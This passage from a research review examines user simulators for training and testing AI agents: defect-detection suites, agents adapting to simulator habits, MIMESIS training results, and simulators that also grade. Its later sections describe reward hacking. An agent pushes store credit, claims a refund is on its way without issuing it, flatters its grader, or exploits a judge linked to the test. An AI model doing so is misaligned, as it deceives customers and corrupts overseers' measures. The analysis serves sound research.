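| VISTA | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Together | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Sim2Real index | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| New suite, population measures | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Front-loading was fairly easy to detect when every simulated user did it, but approval of broken work was much harder to detect. Even VISTA's best measure almost always gave higher scores to users who approved broken work, and some suites' composite scores also favoured them. These users may have scored so well because VISTA checks whether users stay consistent with their specifications, and a user who just says "perfect" gives it little to mark as inconsistent.

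A measure of goal pursuit can also miss a change of goal. In one session, a real user wanted to start a YouTube channel and chose alternate history as its topic. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries instead, then asked for a name, logo and banner to match. The replay still scored full marks on both VISTA's goal-consistency measure and SWE-Together's measure of recalled intentions, because the simulated user was still building a YouTube channel. This defect was not planted, as the ordinary simulator changed the topic unprompted.

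### A test at three levels

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a suite that detects all ten defects under the same rule. It first tests how useful the simulator is for comparing agents. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labels each of the simulated user's reactions. An agent's satisfaction score rises when users accept its work or finish the session, and falls when they correct or reject the work. The suite ranks the agents by this score and compares the ranking with one from an independent source, such as the reactions of real users.

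The next level compares simulated users as a group with real users as a group. It measures their mix of actions (such as refining a request or reporting a bug), the length and style of their messages, how their feedback changes after an error, and how much of the information comes from the user. The last level compares each replay with the session it came from, to check whether the simulated user kept the original person's goal, constraints and persona. Where possible, the judge also looks at the files the agent produced.

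Detecting a defect across many pairs of replays is easier than screening out individual bad conversations. The best measure in the new suite would have to discard 90% of the normal replays to let through only 5% of those that were unfaithful to the original user, and the existing suites did worse. The new population measures separated the groups perfectly when every replay had the defect of approving broken work, but they failed to detect it when half or fewer did. A simulator that approves broken work only some of the time could therefore go undetected.

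Stopping early is a fault, but it brought simulated users closer to real ones on the population measures because it offset another fault, which was that the normal simulator talked for longer than people did. The constraint measure detected early stopping, but the normal replay scored higher in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half.

The score of ten out of ten also calls for some caution, because the same team chose the defects and designed the suite in response to what other suites missed. It doesn't show that the suite catches defects it wasn't designed for. The team created all but one of the defects by changing the simulator's instructions or profiles, and created the other, early stopping, by cutting conversations short. A simulator trained with a reward, however, tends to develop habits that its training grader fails to notice, and the suite's judge might miss them too. One practical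 safeguard would be to use the simulator from before reinforcement learning as the control and replay the same sessions with both versions.

When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues applied the suite to six simulators on 351 real sessions, none was best at all three levels. The simulator that agreed best with the real users' ranking of nine agents put about 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order. MIMESIS-9B came last overall, scoring 51 out of 100 compared with 70 for a prompted Claude Sonnet 5, although it beat prompted models on several other benchmarks. The gap partly reflects the simulators' different inputs, because MIMESIS-9B received only a goal and the agent's text, while Sonnet 5 worked from a full profile.

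### How an agent comes to rely on its simulator

During training, the agent adapts to the simulator's habits as part of its environment. Suppose an agent for the online shop can either act on the first message or check the details first. Checking always leads to the right result but takes an extra turn, which lowers the reward by 0.05. Acting on the first message always fails if necessary details are missing. The simulated customer gives every necessary detail at the start in 98% of conversations, while real customers do so in 30%.

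With the simulator, acting at once earns an average of 0.98 and checking earns 0.95, so training favours acting at once. With real customers, acting at once earns 0.30, while checking still earns 0.95. Even without a penalty for checking, the agent would benefit from it in only one simulated conversation in fifty.

An agent trained with a simulator that gives in too easily can learn to push customers to accept store credit, at least when the reward depends on the customer's satisfaction instead of the database.

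In an example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues with no planted defect, the simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent produced both image files. The other supplied only text prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". If its satisfaction had been the reward, an agent would have had no incentive to make the files, and any penalty for extra work would have favoured the text prompts.

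The negotiation agents of Lewis and colleagues closed far fewer deals with people than with their simulated partner. The newer experiments compare agents trained with different simulators to test whether a better simulator prevents some of this drop in performance.

### Training agents with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B for 100 steps with GRPO, once with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and once with MIMESIS-9B. Both simulators stayed fixed during training. They then tested the two agents in eight environments, three of them new, with nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered. The agent trained with MIMESIS-9B did better with all nine.

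The table shows average scores across the nine test users. TauGym contains customer-service tasks from *τ-Bench*.

| Agent's training | Overall | TauGym | TravelGym | FunctionGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| With GPT-5.5 | 26.1 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 6.3 |
| With MIMESIS | 29.5 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| With MIMESIS and coaching | 31.1 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

GPT-5.5 may be too cooperative, but training with it still produced about two-thirds of the overall improvement that training with MIMESIS did. On FunctionGym, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored more than three times as high as the one trained with GPT-5.5. On the customer-service tasks, it scored 1.4 points higher, or about two tasks out of 165, and it did worse with two of the nine test users. It did better in two of the three new environments and about the same in the third.

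The result held across nine test users, so it probably doesn't depend on any one of them. But all nine apparently tested the same pair of agents, so a second training run might give a different result. It is also unclear why MIMESIS helped. MIMESIS's own training included deliberately difficult behaviour, so the agent may have benefited from realistic users or simply from harder ones. Training agents with a version of MIMESIS that lacks this behaviour would help distinguish the two explanations.

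All the test users were language models, which may share habits that people don't have, including some that Zhou, Sun and colleagues found in almost every general-purpose model. The results therefore show that the agent became less dependent on one simulator, but not that it became better at serving people.

### Other simulators and a test with people

A smaller comparison suggests the same. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with each of three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma simulator. One followed a prompt, another had learned to imitate real users' messages, and the third had also learned to write out its opinion of each answer before replying. A separate judge supplied the reward in all three cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked the assistants' answers to 1,024 new tasks against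 lists of requirements.

The untrained assistant met 28.8% of the requirements. Training raised this to 39.8% with the prompted simulator, 40.6% with the imitation-trained one and 41.1% with the one that wrote out its opinions. Training with any of the simulators therefore added at least 11 points, and the choice of simulator changed the result by at most 1.3. That difference is about the size of the variation between repeated samples from one assistant. The test also involved no conversation with a user, so it probably missed some of what an assistant learns from a realistic simulator.

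In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh and colleagues trained assistants with the same procedure and varied only the simulator. According to Phan and colleagues, Suh's team validated the resulting assistants with other simulators and with 283 human participants. Naous and colleagues report that simulators fine-tuned on user behaviour produced better assistants than prompted simulators did.

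This is the most direct support for the idea that a more realistic simulator makes a better training partner. It doesn't show whether training a fine-tuned simulator further on a goal-completion reward would help the agent more or undo some of the benefit. To find out, researchers would have to train one agent with the simulator from before reinforcement learning and another with the simulator from after it, then test both with real customers. None of these experiments did this.

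### When the simulator also supplies the reward

In most agent training, the simulator only writes the user's messages, and a database check or a separate judge provides the reward. Naous and colleagues had the simulator do both. Before each message, it writes a private evaluation that comments on the assistant's last answer, states whether the assistant followed the instruction, and gives a rating from 1 to 5. The assistant's reward is the average rating over the conversation.

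The simulator learned from evaluations that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote by reading real conversations with ChatGPT and inferring what each user thought. Most users don't state their opinion, so these evaluations are partly guesses. To check the simulator against real opinions, the researchers used 909 conversations in which people had rated the assistant themselves. The 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings correlated with people's at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. A 27-billion-parameter version did no better than the small one.

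Assistants trained on the simulator's own ratings met 41.4% of requirements, compared with 41.1% for those trained on rewards from a 14-billion-parameter judge. That difference is too small to mean much, but training on the simulator's ratings took less than half the computation because no judge had to run.

The savings come with a risk that the experiment did not measure. A simulator that is too easily satisfied will both respond too kindly and rate too highly, with no other grader to correct it. Suppose a simulated user approves unfinished work in 30% of cases, and a separate judge overlooks it in 20%. If their errors are independent and the agent needs approval from both, unfinished work earns a reward in 6% of cases, compared with 30% when the simulator does both jobs.

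The agent can also influence its grader directly, because the model that rates it reads everything it writes. Naous and colleagues restricted the simulator's evaluations to what a user could notice. This makes them more realistic, but a customer can't see whether a refund has gone through. An agent that confidently says the money is on its way could get a 5 without issuing the refund, while a check of the database would give it no reward. Reassurance and flattery might also raise the rating.

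A goal-completion reward could make this worse. Suppose a simulator has learned that its training grader counts the jacket exchange as pursued once the simulator mentions the jacket. If the simulator then treats the exchange as settled when it rates the agent, the agent gets full marks for acknowledging the request without exchanging the jacket. An agent trained on those ratings would learn to exploit this, and both scores would rise. Nobody has trained an agent with this combination, so how often it would happen is unknown.

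The published test might not reveal such a problem. Gemini wrote the ratings that the simulator imitated and also graded the finished assistants, so an assistant that had learned to exploit Gemini's preferences could score well on both. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained against a judge similarly connected to the test grader could mislead both.

This is less likely to explain the whole gain because the prompted simulator, which had not trained on Gemini's ratings, also gave ratings that worked about as well as the separate judge's (40.5% against 39.8%). But Gemini still produced the final score in that comparison. Naous and colleagues compared the simulator's ratings with people's, but did not have people use the assistants trained on those ratings.
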